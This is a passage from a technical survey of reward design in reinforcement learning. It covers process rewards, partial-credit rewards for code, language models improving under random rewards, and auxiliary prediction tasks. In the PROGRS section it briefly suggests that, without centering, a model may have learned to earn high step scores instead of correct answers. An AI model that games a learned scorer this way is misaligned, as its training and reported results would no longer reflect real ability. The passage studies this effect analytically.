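The same rescaling makes one GSM8K result hard to explain. A process-reward weight of 0.1 gave 49.30%, below the 53.75% for outcome rewards alone, while weights of 0.5 and above did better. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted. But in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 produce the same advantages. The weight matters only in mixed groups, where 0.1 is close to no process reward. If the drop is real, step scores probably hurt in the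 uniform groups and helped in the mixed ones. Chance variation between single runs is a simpler explanation.

Large weights carry a different risk, which is that a wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. This happens when the wrong answer's average step score is higher by more than (1 − w)/w. It can't happen at a weight of 0.5, because the gap would have to exceed 1, but at 0.9 a gap of just over 0.11 is enough. The risk was probably smaller on GSM8K than this suggests, because the last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the final answer, so the process reward already contained much of the outcome reward.

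### High scores for wrong answers

A learned scorer can give a high score to a solution that reads well but reaches the wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a model that had to maximize an expression in four variables. Its solution assumed that all four were equal and derived 3/4 in a series of tidy steps. The correct maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81, but the scorer still gave the solution 0.736 out of 1.

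Their method, PROGRS, uses a fixed scorer with 7 billion parameters to estimate each step's chance of being correct. It averages these estimates over the solution, with a penalty where they fluctuate sharply between neighbouring steps. The result enters the update as a bonus:

advantage = outcome advantage + c × adjusted step score,

where c sets the strength of the bonus. Because the method adds this bonus after the group comparison, GRPO's usual subtraction of the mean does not apply to it. If every answer in a group is wrong, raw step scores would make all of them more probable.

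PROGRS prevents this with outcome-conditioned centering. For each prompt, it subtracts the average step score of the wrong answers from each wrong answer's score and leaves the scores of correct answers unchanged. In the example, the wrong answers averaged 0.643, so the adjusted score was 0.093. A wrong answer gains only if its steps score higher than the average for wrong answers.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tested this on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The outcome-only baseline used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. All results below are percentages of problems solved after training with eight answers per prompt.

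| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.40 | 31.34 | 48.75 | 14.63 |
| Step scores without centering | 67.78 | 30.77 | 54.00 | 20.15 |
| Step scores with centering | 74.92 | 35.06 | 59.00 | 22.13 |

Removing the centering lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 7 points, to slightly below the outcome-only baseline. Uncentered step scores still beat outcome rewards alone on AMC 2023 and MinervaMath. Answers also became longer on several benchmarks without centering, which may be a sign that the model was learning to get high step scores rather than correct answers.

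Rezaei Ravari and colleagues center by subtracting an average only from wrong answers, which widens the gap between right and wrong answers by c times that average. Centering therefore also strengthens the outcome signal. They argue that it leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces its noise, which would be true if they subtracted the same constant from every answer.

Two of their other results fit this explanation. With four answers per prompt, the model scored 63.8% on MATH-500 when they subtracted a single average from all the answers, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS. They also report that centering the correct answers lowered performance in preliminary experiments. Some of the gain from PROGRS may therefore come from rewarding correct answers more strongly, rather than from what the scorer detected in the steps. An outcome-only run with an equally large extra bonus for correct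 answers would test this.

How step scores enter the update can matter as much as whether they are used at all. In the same group of experiments, a method that gives each step its own reward, which could in principle assign credit more precisely, reached 65.7% on MATH-500. Converting step scores to rankings gave 60.9%, and discarding answers with erratic scores gave 63.0%. All three methods used four answers per prompt, as did the PROGRS run that reached 74.1%.

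### Credit for passing some of the tests

In programming, the natural counterpart to a process reward is a reward for passing some of the tests. An acceptable program must give the right output within time and memory limits, so a slow program may pass tests with small inputs and fail those with large ones. Rewarding a model for passing the small tests could guide its learning when it rarely writes a fully acceptable program.

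Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, tested an all-or-nothing version of this idea. A program earned the full reward if it passed every test with an input shorter than a set threshold. The researchers trained separate models with thresholds from 100 to 1 million characters, and one model whose programs had to pass every test. They judged all the models on the complete test suites of new problems.

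Zheng and colleagues found that, on hard problems, models trained with looser rewards wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while models trained with stricter rewards wrote more that gave wrong outputs or crashed. Both solved almost the same share of problems. This trade-off appeared with different random seeds and in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The smaller model showed it even on medium problems, which suggests that the trade-off appears wherever problems approach the limit of a model's ability.

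Some of the slow programs might also have been wrong, so the researchers gave them 100 times as much time and had a language model judge those that still did not finish. They reclassified between 5% and 32% of the time and memory failures as wrong programs, but the trade-off remained.

The reward changed what the models learned and which problems they solved, even though it did not raise the total number solved. The researchers combined the weights of a loosely rewarded model and a strictly rewarded one in different proportions, including some that extrapolated beyond either model. For 47.2% of the hard problems, some combinations could solve the problem and others could not. The comparison did not include a graded reward that rises with the share of tests passed.

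Zheng and colleagues used graded rewards at an earlier stage, to teach the larger model to use a Python tool. A correct solution earned up to 1 point, depending on how the model had used the tool, and a failed attempt lost less if the model had tried the tool. The researchers then trained the original model to imitate the successful attempts. This is another way to limit the side effects of shaping, because the shaped model only supplies examples and the next stage starts from the original model. The later comparison of thresholds used only all-or-nothing rewards.

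### Why the results differ

| Study | Size of trained model | Source of the added signal | Can it separate failed answers? | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Worked solutions | Yes | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | 7 billion | Learned scorer that can run code | Yes | One run shown per reward |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.1 billion | Exact reasoning from the story generator | No | No |
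| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | 1.5 and 7 billion | Learned scorer | Yes | Ten seeds, but unclear whether for training or testing |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | Tests with small inputs | Yes | Yes |

The source of the step scores is one likely reason for the disagreement. Worked solutions and story generators provide reliable labels, and both studies that used them found benefits. Learned scorers make mistakes, particularly outside the field they were trained in. Qiu and colleagues showed this by using several scorers to choose the best of 16 answers to data-analysis questions. A mathematics scorer with 72 billion parameters was correct 29.11% of the time, which was worse than taking the most common answer (38.00%). Their own scorer, with 4 billion parameters, reached 40.89%. They trained it on more than 7,000 examples labelled by a larger language model, whose labels agreed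 with human judgment in 86 of 100 checks.

The studies also differ in how they limit rewards for wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues ensured that a successful attempt always earned more than a failed one, and Zhu and colleagues gave wrong answers no reward. But in PROGRS without centering, wrong answers could receive a substantial bonus. This may explain why one learned scorer helped while another sometimes did harm, although the two studies also used different tasks and models.

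How much room a model has to improve also matters. The GSM8K study started from a very small model, and its outcome-only version still failed nearly half of the grade-school problems. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of model size, because they used the same scorer for two sizes of model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS reached 81.5% on MATH-500, while an outcome-only version reached 77.3%. On AMC 2023, however, the outcome-only version scored 66.0% and PROGRS scored 57.0%. A scorer may be less useful for training a model of its own size.

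None of these five comparisons includes a placebo reward, so none tests the content effect. *PAPO* is an exception among process-reward studies because it includes random scores as a control. A similar control here would shuffle the step scores among the wrong answers to each prompt, and separately among the correct ones. This would preserve the spread of the scores and their relationship to the outcome, but remove their information about which answers had better steps.

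## Language models that improve under random rewards

In 2025, researchers rewarded a language model's answers at random during training, and its mathematics score rose almost as much as it did with correct rewards. Other groups have since disputed the source of the gain. The random reward replaced the task reward instead of adding to it, so these experiments test the value of reward information in general, not of shaping rewards in particular.

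### Training on coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward of 1 or 0. Between training runs, Shao and colleagues changed only the rule for earning the 1. They tested each trained model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the original model had scored 49.4%.

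| Rule for earning the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Answer matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Answer matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Answer puts some final result in a box | 13.8 |

The rule based on wrong answers still carries some information, because many of the wrong labels may be close to the truth and the model has to state a recognizable answer to match one. A coin flip carries no information, so at face value the content of correct rewards accounts for 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, about a quarter of the gain they produce.

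Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, instead of 0.5, also raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, all the rewards were identical and nothing changed.

GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, so the fact that most of the rewarded answers are correct doesn't explain why coin flips help. If 12 of the 16 answers are correct, a fair coin on average rewards six of them and penalizes the other six just as strongly.

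The effect did not appear in most other models. Under random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly stayed flat or got worse, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods that need little or no labelled data. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others, so testing only on Qwen could make either method seem general.

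### How clipping could favour familiar answers

Under coin-flip rewards, the updates' effects on each token's probability cancel out on average, so a consistent change in behaviour must have another cause. Shao and colleagues proposed clipping, a safeguard that GRPO takes from PPO. In this setup, the model writes a batch of answers, and training then makes eight updates from it. Clipping uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the batch, and limits the effect of further updates once that ratio leaves a set range, here 0.8 to 1.2.

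When the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is above 1.2, only negative advantages still have an effect, and they lower the probability; the reverse is true below 0.8, where only positive advantages have an effect and raise it. A coin flip produces both signs equally often, so outside this range half of the advantages still push the token back towards its old probability.

The upper limit constrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the limit never pushes this token back down as it rises. A token with an old probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, after a rise of only 0.004. As likely tokens drift upwards, the model increasingly does what it already tended to do. This raises its score only if those tendencies lead to correct answers.

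Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways, none of which produced a meaningful improvement on average. Two of them allowed only one update per batch, which gives the probabilities no time to drift but also cuts the number of updates to an eighth. That reduction could by itself explain why these runs changed little. The third deleted the clipping step and kept all the updates. Its runs were erratic, and some reached high accuracy. Chance can produce this pattern. If the random rewards happen to favour a useful habit early on, the habit becomes more common and the score rises, while the opposite may happen in another run.

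Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their study. In the abstract revised in February 2026, they present clipping bias as the explanation. They also warn that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues focused most closely on the model's habit of reasoning in code. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python, although the model could not run the code and predicted the output itself. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

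If each style had kept its original accuracy, this shift would have raised the score to

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%,

a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half of the 21.4. The calculation is rough, because the model may have used code mainly on problems that suited it.

Experiments support the idea that reasoning in code raises the model's score. When the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The Interconnects commentary *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that much of the training simply helps Qwen models use their code reasoning more.

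But code explains only part of the improvement. When only answers without Python could earn the format reward, the gain disappeared. With the reward for wrong answers, though, the same restriction made no difference on MATH-500 and reduced but did not eliminate the gains on harder tests. Rewarding the model for avoiding repeated text also raised its score, so training could strengthen more than one useful behavior.

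With correct rewards, by contrast, the model's use of code rose sharply at first and then gradually fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. The two models therefore learned different things despite fairly similar final scores, and the 7.7-point difference may understate how much the information in the correct reward mattered.

### Whether the model already knew the test

MATH-500 and its solutions were available online before Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of memorization by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the problems in a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer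 than both models.

This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data. It does not show that random rewards work by bringing out memorized answers. For that, Wu and colleagues needed problems the model could not have seen, so they wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions such as

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81².

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others, in separate experiments with expressions of 5 and 10 steps. Because the model rarely matched every decimal place, the correct reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how close the answer was. With this reward, the model improved steadily until it exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain. Reversing the correct reward quickly ruined performance.

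The experiment shows that the effect of random rewards depends on the task, but its problems differed from competition mathematics in more than novelty. Long decimal arithmetic is a different kind of task and may offer fewer useful behaviors to strengthen. Newly written competition problems make a closer comparison, and Shao and colleagues had tested some. On the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the models, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Wu and colleagues' completion test fits this pattern. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems exactly and none of the 2025 ones. Each edition has only 30 problems, so these results are noisy.

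Memorization and clipping can work together. Wu and colleagues point out that the tokens in a memorized answer already have high probabilities, and clipping allows those probabilities to rise. In their 10-step arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, with clipping limits at 0.4 and 0.6. Updates seldom moved the probability outside that range, so the upward and downward pushes continued to cancel.

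Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. While Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, they tracked its perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. They then copied internal activity from the trained network into the original one, one layer at a time. Copying from layers up to the 20th recovered many of the correct answers, but copying from later layers recovered far fewer. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons in the layers up to the 20th, they could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests.

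This shows that part of the network influences the gain, but the case for memorization is weaker than it looks. Yan and colleagues treated every question that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what the analysis is meant to establish. Random and other uninformative rewards had a large effect on MinervaMath, one of their two main test sets, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems when they were truncated. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the gain on that set.

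Yan and colleagues also saw a small improvement on LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of memorization. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute the improvement to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

### Gains without clipping, and runs without gains

In 2025 Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reported that random rewards did not reliably improve language models' scores. With GRPO and PPO, random rewards could raise or lower the score considerably. With two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, the score stayed flat under random rewards and rose only with correct ones. The researchers also tested GRPO on a toy problem with no language model, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options. GRPO drifted towards the options that were most likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient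 method, did not. GRPO therefore seems to favour choices that are already likely, but the language-model runs suggest that this does not reliably raise the score.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, questioned whether clipping was strong enough to matter. They calculated that, with Shao and colleagues' settings, the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their own runs with this model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

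The ratio alone doesn't rule clipping out, because random pushes partly cancel over time. Over n independent updates, they add up roughly in proportion to √n, while a consistent push adds up in proportion to n, so a consistent push one-seventeenth the size would catch up after about 17² = 289 updates. The actual correction may be smaller or less consistent than this, so the calculation shows only that a small bias can matter in a long run.

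The training runs are better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping. Scores often improved without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping lowered the entropy of the model's outputs, making them less varied, but scores could improve whether entropy rose or fell. These results contradict Shao and colleagues' finding that improvement requires clipping. The two groups used different prompts and training software, and outcomes varied too much between runs for a handful on each side to settle the disagreement.

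Chen and colleagues also found gains in other models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then its updates became unstable and the score collapsed. It also improved with clipping, as did the larger QwQ-32B. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress when trained on harder competition problems, and a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters did not match the distilled Llama model's gains.

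Chen and colleagues conclude from this that random rewards help models that are strong relative to the training problems, and that contamination cannot explain the gains. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. QwQ-32B comes from the same developers as Qwen2.5-Math, and they report contamination on MATH-500 in both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama model.

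Their mathematical account also leaves the rise unexplained. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. With correct rewards, the amounts by which the correct answers exceed the group's average reward add up to

n(G − n)/G,

which is 3 when 12 of 16 answers are correct. Chen and colleagues show that replacing these rewards with coin flips reduces this total by n(G − n)/G on average. The loss equals the original total, so correct answers receive no net encouragement, however strong the model is. The variance of the loss is n(G − n)/(4G), which falls from 1 when 8 of the 16 answers are correct to 0.44 when 14 are. This helps explain why strong models have steadier runs, but not why their average score should rise.

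### Identical answers and identical coin flips

If the model's current accuracy determined the benefit, two models trained on the same answers and rewards should respond similarly. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two checkpoints (saved stages) of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The earlier one came from the end of general pretraining. The later one had also trained on 5 billion tokens from a curated mixture that included task-focused material.

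Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems. Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to the answers and trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs per combination. Within a set, both checkpoints received the same answers and rewards.

| Source of answers | Learner | Accuracy before training | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
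| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. The quality of the answers and the results of the coin flips cannot explain this, because both were the same for the two checkpoints. Something the model acquired between them made it more responsive. A small amount of task-focused training may have given it skills that it did not yet use reliably.

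In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took a somewhat later checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, and replaced every training question with random tokens. In half of the runs, they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. The best of the 32 runs with the instruction reached 68.5%, while accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs without it. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

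A model can therefore improve at mathematics without seeing a valid problem or an informative reward during training, as long as the prompt makes it write as if it were solving a valid problem. Memorization cannot explain the improvement, because the test problems were new. But the instruction also specified how to present the answer, so the model may have learned mostly to reason at length and finish in the right format. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training may only have made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

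They also proved that independent coin flips carry no information about which answers are correct. Swapping the answer key for another would not change training, provided nobody uses the key to decide when to stop or which run to keep. A researcher who reports the best of 32 runs has used the key to choose it, so the average is a fairer measure of what random rewards achieve.

When the later checkpoint learned from its own fresh answers, accuracy rose by 26.8 points on average, but this gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve checkpoints that Mao and colleagues tested from this stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. At the end of general pretraining, correct rewards already raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3.

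### How good the model was before training

A low starting score makes any later gain look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including Shao and colleagues' study. They found that most of the papers reported starting scores substantially below official or standardized results for the same models. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was lower than the untrained model's score under proper testing. Likely causes of the low starting scores included unsuitable prompts, sampling settings and length limits, and software that failed to find the answer in the model's text.

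In Shao and colleagues' data, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score depended heavily on the prompt. The model scored 49.4% with its default prompt and between 55.8% and 63.2% with three other sensible ones. Placing a paragraph of Latin filler text before the question raised the score to 68.8%, a gain of 19.4 points over the default without any training. Compared with that score, random rewards improved the model by only 2.0 points, while correct rewards improved it by 9.7.

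This comparison may understate the benefit of training, because a better prompt might also help the trained models. A commenter on the forum post *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* made the same objection to Chandak and colleagues, saying that better testing might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing every model in one setup would be ideal. Wu and colleagues' replication comes closer to this. They found that the untrained model did much better without its official chat template, the standard text that marks the user's and the model's turns. Training with random rewards mostly brought the model up to the level it had already reached without the template.

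The untrained model's starting score was low partly because the grading software could not read some of its answers. With the default prompt, only 78.9% were readable. If the others had been readable and equally accurate, the score would have been 49.4/0.789, or about 62.6%, a gain of 13.2 points. This is close to the 13.8 points that Shao and colleagues gained by rewarding the box alone. But readability does not fully explain the improvement with the Latin text, where 84.1% of answers were readable, a small increase compared with the rise in accuracy.

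*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how answer format affected the scores of released models trained on correct rewards. In one example, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but software that looked only for a box gave credit only to the trained model. Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts either format. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain. When language models graded the answers instead, the share was 77%.

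The share of the gain explained by format varied with the model and the test. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format explained almost none of the gain, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked. On MATH-500, the format gain was also close to zero when measured with software that reads only boxed answers, because nearly all the readable answers were boxed both before and after training. Lyu's result therefore does not explain the gains on MATH-500. Some of the unreadable answers in Shao and colleagues' experiment may have been unfinished rather than unboxed, for example because the model kept repeating itself. Learning to finish an answer is a real change in behaviour, but it is hardly an improvement in mathematical ability.

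### Which explanations remain, and what to control for

The evidence suggests that random rewards improve different models for different reasons. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links such surprising findings to how well a model already fits the task. This generalization is useful, but it leaves open what the fit consists of.

| Model and test | Effect of random rewards | Explanations that remain plausible |
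|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Often large gains, but some runs decline | Low starting score, readable answers, use of code, memorized problems |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new arithmetic | No reliable gain | Few existing habits that help |
| Original Llama models on MATH-500 | Little gain, or a loss | Few existing habits that help |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500 | Gains, with a later collapse when unclipped | Strong starting model, perhaps memorized problems |
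| OLMo-2 on new word problems | Large gains in some runs at some checkpoints | Skills that the model seldom used, strengthened by chance |

Language models can improve under random rewards without having memorized the test problems, since OLMo-2 improved on new ones. They can also improve without clipping, as Chen and colleagues' models did, though clipping may still make some gains more likely. In all the successful cases, the starting model could already do better than its score suggested.

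After this episode, studies that credit a reward with improving a language model need four controls. One is a group of runs with random rewards, which the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends as a diagnostic. Outcomes vary so much that a single random run is not enough. Random rewards may also update the model more than correct rewards do, because a prompt produces no update when all its answers get the same reward. With 16 answers per prompt, a fair coin does this in only one of 32,768 groups on average, whereas correct rewards often do it on very easy and very hard prompts. Controls that shuffle the real rewards or match the amount of updating account for this difference more precisely.

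Experiments should include models from several families because habits such as reasoning in code are specific to particular models. A benchmark written after the models' release guards against memorization, as long as it is similar to the original test in difficulty and style. The untrained model should be tested with a prompt chosen as carefully as the training settings, and with the same grading software and length limit as the trained model.

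These controls matter for shaping rewards too, but the size of the random-reward effect may not carry over. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the coin flip was the only reward, whereas a random shaping reward adds noise to a task reward that may already be training the model well. This may be one reason the model in *PAPO* did worse with random process scores than with the outcome reward alone.

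## Auxiliary prediction tasks and random prediction targets

Agents can also train on random auxiliary losses, which in some experiments worked as well as carefully designed ones. This resembles the results with coin-flip rewards, but a random prediction target, unlike a coin flip, often contains a good deal of information about the environment.

### How an auxiliary loss reaches the policy

The network of a modern agent has two main parts. The shared layers turn each observation into a list of numbers, called its features or representation. A smaller output layer, or head, reads the features and produces the probabilities of the actions. An auxiliary loss adds a second head, which reads the same features and makes the extra prediction. Training then minimizes a weighted sum:

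total loss = policy loss + λ × auxiliary loss.

The auxiliary loss changes the second head and the shared layers but not the policy head, so it affects behaviour only by changing the features the policy head receives. Suppose two similar corridors in a maze lead to different rooms. If the shared layers give both corridors the same features, the agent must act the same way in both. To predict the next room, the agent needs different features for each corridor, and the policy head can then learn to turn left in one and right in the other.

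If the agent instead receives the same signal as a reward for correct predictions, it can collect that reward by facing a blank wall, where the next view is easy to predict. An auxiliary loss doesn't create this incentive, but it also can't lead an agent towards a reward it has never found. It can still train the shared layers when every advantage is zero.

Potential-based shaping and auxiliary prediction losses can lead to similar results. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained small networks with memory on tasks with a hidden state, such as whether a sequence has contained an even number of 1s. In that task, the agent chose about half of the symbols and earned a reward only if the final count was even. Allchin then tested how accurately a simple classifier could read the hidden state from the agent's features. With potential-based shaping, the classifier beat the best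 constant guess by 30 percentage points on this task and by 35 on a task that involved counting in threes. With an auxiliary loss for predicting the state, the margins were 28 and 36 points. Both signals relied on full knowledge of the hidden state, which designers rarely have.

### The UNREAL agent

Auxiliary losses became prominent in 2016, when Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016), in *Loss is its own Reward*, reported that they improved both learning speed and returns. In the same year, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, introduced UNREAL, an agent that added three tasks to the A3C learner:

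- Pixel control divides the middle of the screen into a 20 × 20 grid and learns, for each cell, which actions would change its pixels the most.
- Reward prediction uses three recent frames to predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples come from moments just before a reward, so that rare rewards still have an influence.
- Value replay trains the agent's estimate of future task reward again on stored experience.

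Pixel control has its own rewards, but the policies for maximizing them never choose the agent's actions. If they did, the agent might spend its time looking at the game's animated walls.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game in which agents explore mazes, collect fruit or play laser tag. A3C alone averaged 54% of an expert human's score, and UNREAL averaged 87%. The median scores were 45% and 92%. On average, UNREAL matched A3C's best performance in about a tenth as many steps. In the ablations, adding any one of the auxiliary tasks to A3C improved performance, and combining tasks improved it further.

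Some of the gains in the ablations may have come from extra training rather than new information. Value replay has the same target as A3C's own value estimate, so its benefit must come from further updates on old experience. The other two tasks also learned from stored experience, which A3C did not use, so part of their benefit may come from extra updates too. The reported averages also come from the best three of 50 runs with different settings, but lucky selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because UNREAL also did better when the researchers compared all the runs in order of score.

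A smaller experiment gives better evidence about whether the content of an auxiliary task matters. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with two other auxiliary losses, tuning each one separately. Learning to control changes in the pixels worked better than predicting the next change, which worked better than reconstructing the current image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than A3C alone. All three losses supplied an extra training signal, so the presence of one cannot explain these differences. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that reconstruction made the network concentrate on irrelevant scenery, because the objects that earn reward are rarely visible.

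### Predicting randomly chosen features

Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, found that randomly chosen prediction tasks did not do badly, even though content can matter this much. They divided each Atari screen into 16 patches and applied the same random formula to each patch to get 16 numbers. The agent had to predict how these numbers would change, including after particular sequences of actions. For example, it might predict how much a patch would change if it went left and then jumped. For a game with 18 actions, the method produced 2,320 such predictions.

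Across 49 Atari games and 12 three-dimensional tasks, with five seeds each, agents with random predictions matched or clearly outperformed both agents with pixel control and agents that predicted task rewards over several time horizons. In a stricter test, Zheng and colleagues prevented the task reward from training the shared layers, so the features came only from random predictions. On Atari, these agents still outperformed the ordinary baseline, in which the task reward trained the whole network.

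The questions had a non-random structure, even though they were about random features. In six Atari games, agents that predicted only one step ahead did worst, and removing the actions from the questions also lowered scores. A small grid world shows why. When the agent predicted only how often it would bump into walls, its learned features could not distinguish positions that were mirror images of each other. When it made predictions for specific sequences of up to three moves, every position had a distinct pattern of answers, and the learned features became as useful as those learned directly from the task. Predicting a single random feature worked less well than predicting bumps into walls, but predicting 64 random features worked equally well.

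The prediction targets are chosen at random, but the environment determines their values. An agent can predict these values only by learning how its actions affect what it sees, and that knowledge is useful for most tasks.

### What happens to features without reward

Random targets may also help by keeping the features from degenerating. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) analysed agents that estimate future reward in environments where rewards are rare. Until an agent finds a reward, the correct estimate is zero for every state. The network can learn this by giving every state nearly the same features, or by making the output head ignore the features.

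Their mathematical model treats training as continuous and follows a network with many heads that all predict the task's value. If the policy and the heads' weights are fixed and there is no reward, the features Φ change at the rate

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ,

where I leaves each feature unchanged and P replaces a feature's value in each state with its average value in the next state. Suppose this averaging multiplies a feature by μ. The feature then shrinks in proportion to e^(−(1 − γμ)t). With γ = 0.99, a feature that is the same everywhere (μ = 1) still has 90% of its size at t = 10. A feature that varies sharply between neighbouring states, with μ = 0.5, has only 0.6% left. The distinctions an agent needs for choosing actions can therefore disappear long before it finds a reward. This loss is called representation collapse.

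As a remedy, Lyle and Rowland have the agent predict the return under each of many random reward functions. The features then converge to the discounted sums of these random rewards, which differ between states with different futures. The agent never receives the random rewards, so they do not directly influence its actions.

The researchers tested the idea on Atari games with a neural-network version of Q-learning. To control for the number of heads, they gave some agents extra heads that all predicted the real task reward. Random rewards generally worked better in games with sparse rewards, especially in Montezuma's Revenge. Lyle and Rowland expected random rewards to hurt performance in games with frequent rewards, but it improved there too, although learning was unstable in Seaquest. Preventing collapse is therefore probably not the only benefit. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation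 Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) adds theoretical and experimental support for predicting the values of random rewards.

### When random targets compete with the task

A network has a limited number of features, and those it devotes to random signals may be of little use for the task. *The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) compared four auxiliary tasks on 57 Atari games, with three seeds each. In one, the agent predicted the highest return it could get if random signals from the screen were its rewards. Another used the same random signals to generate policies, but the agent predicted how much task reward those policies would earn. The other two were based on the agent's past policies or past value estimates.

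Of the four tasks, predicting the random signals performed worst overall. The second task did better with the same signals, which suggests that relating the predictions to the task reward made them more useful. The tasks based on the agent's own past performed best. As an agent improves, it has to estimate the value of one policy after another, and features that suited earlier policies are likely to suit the next one too.

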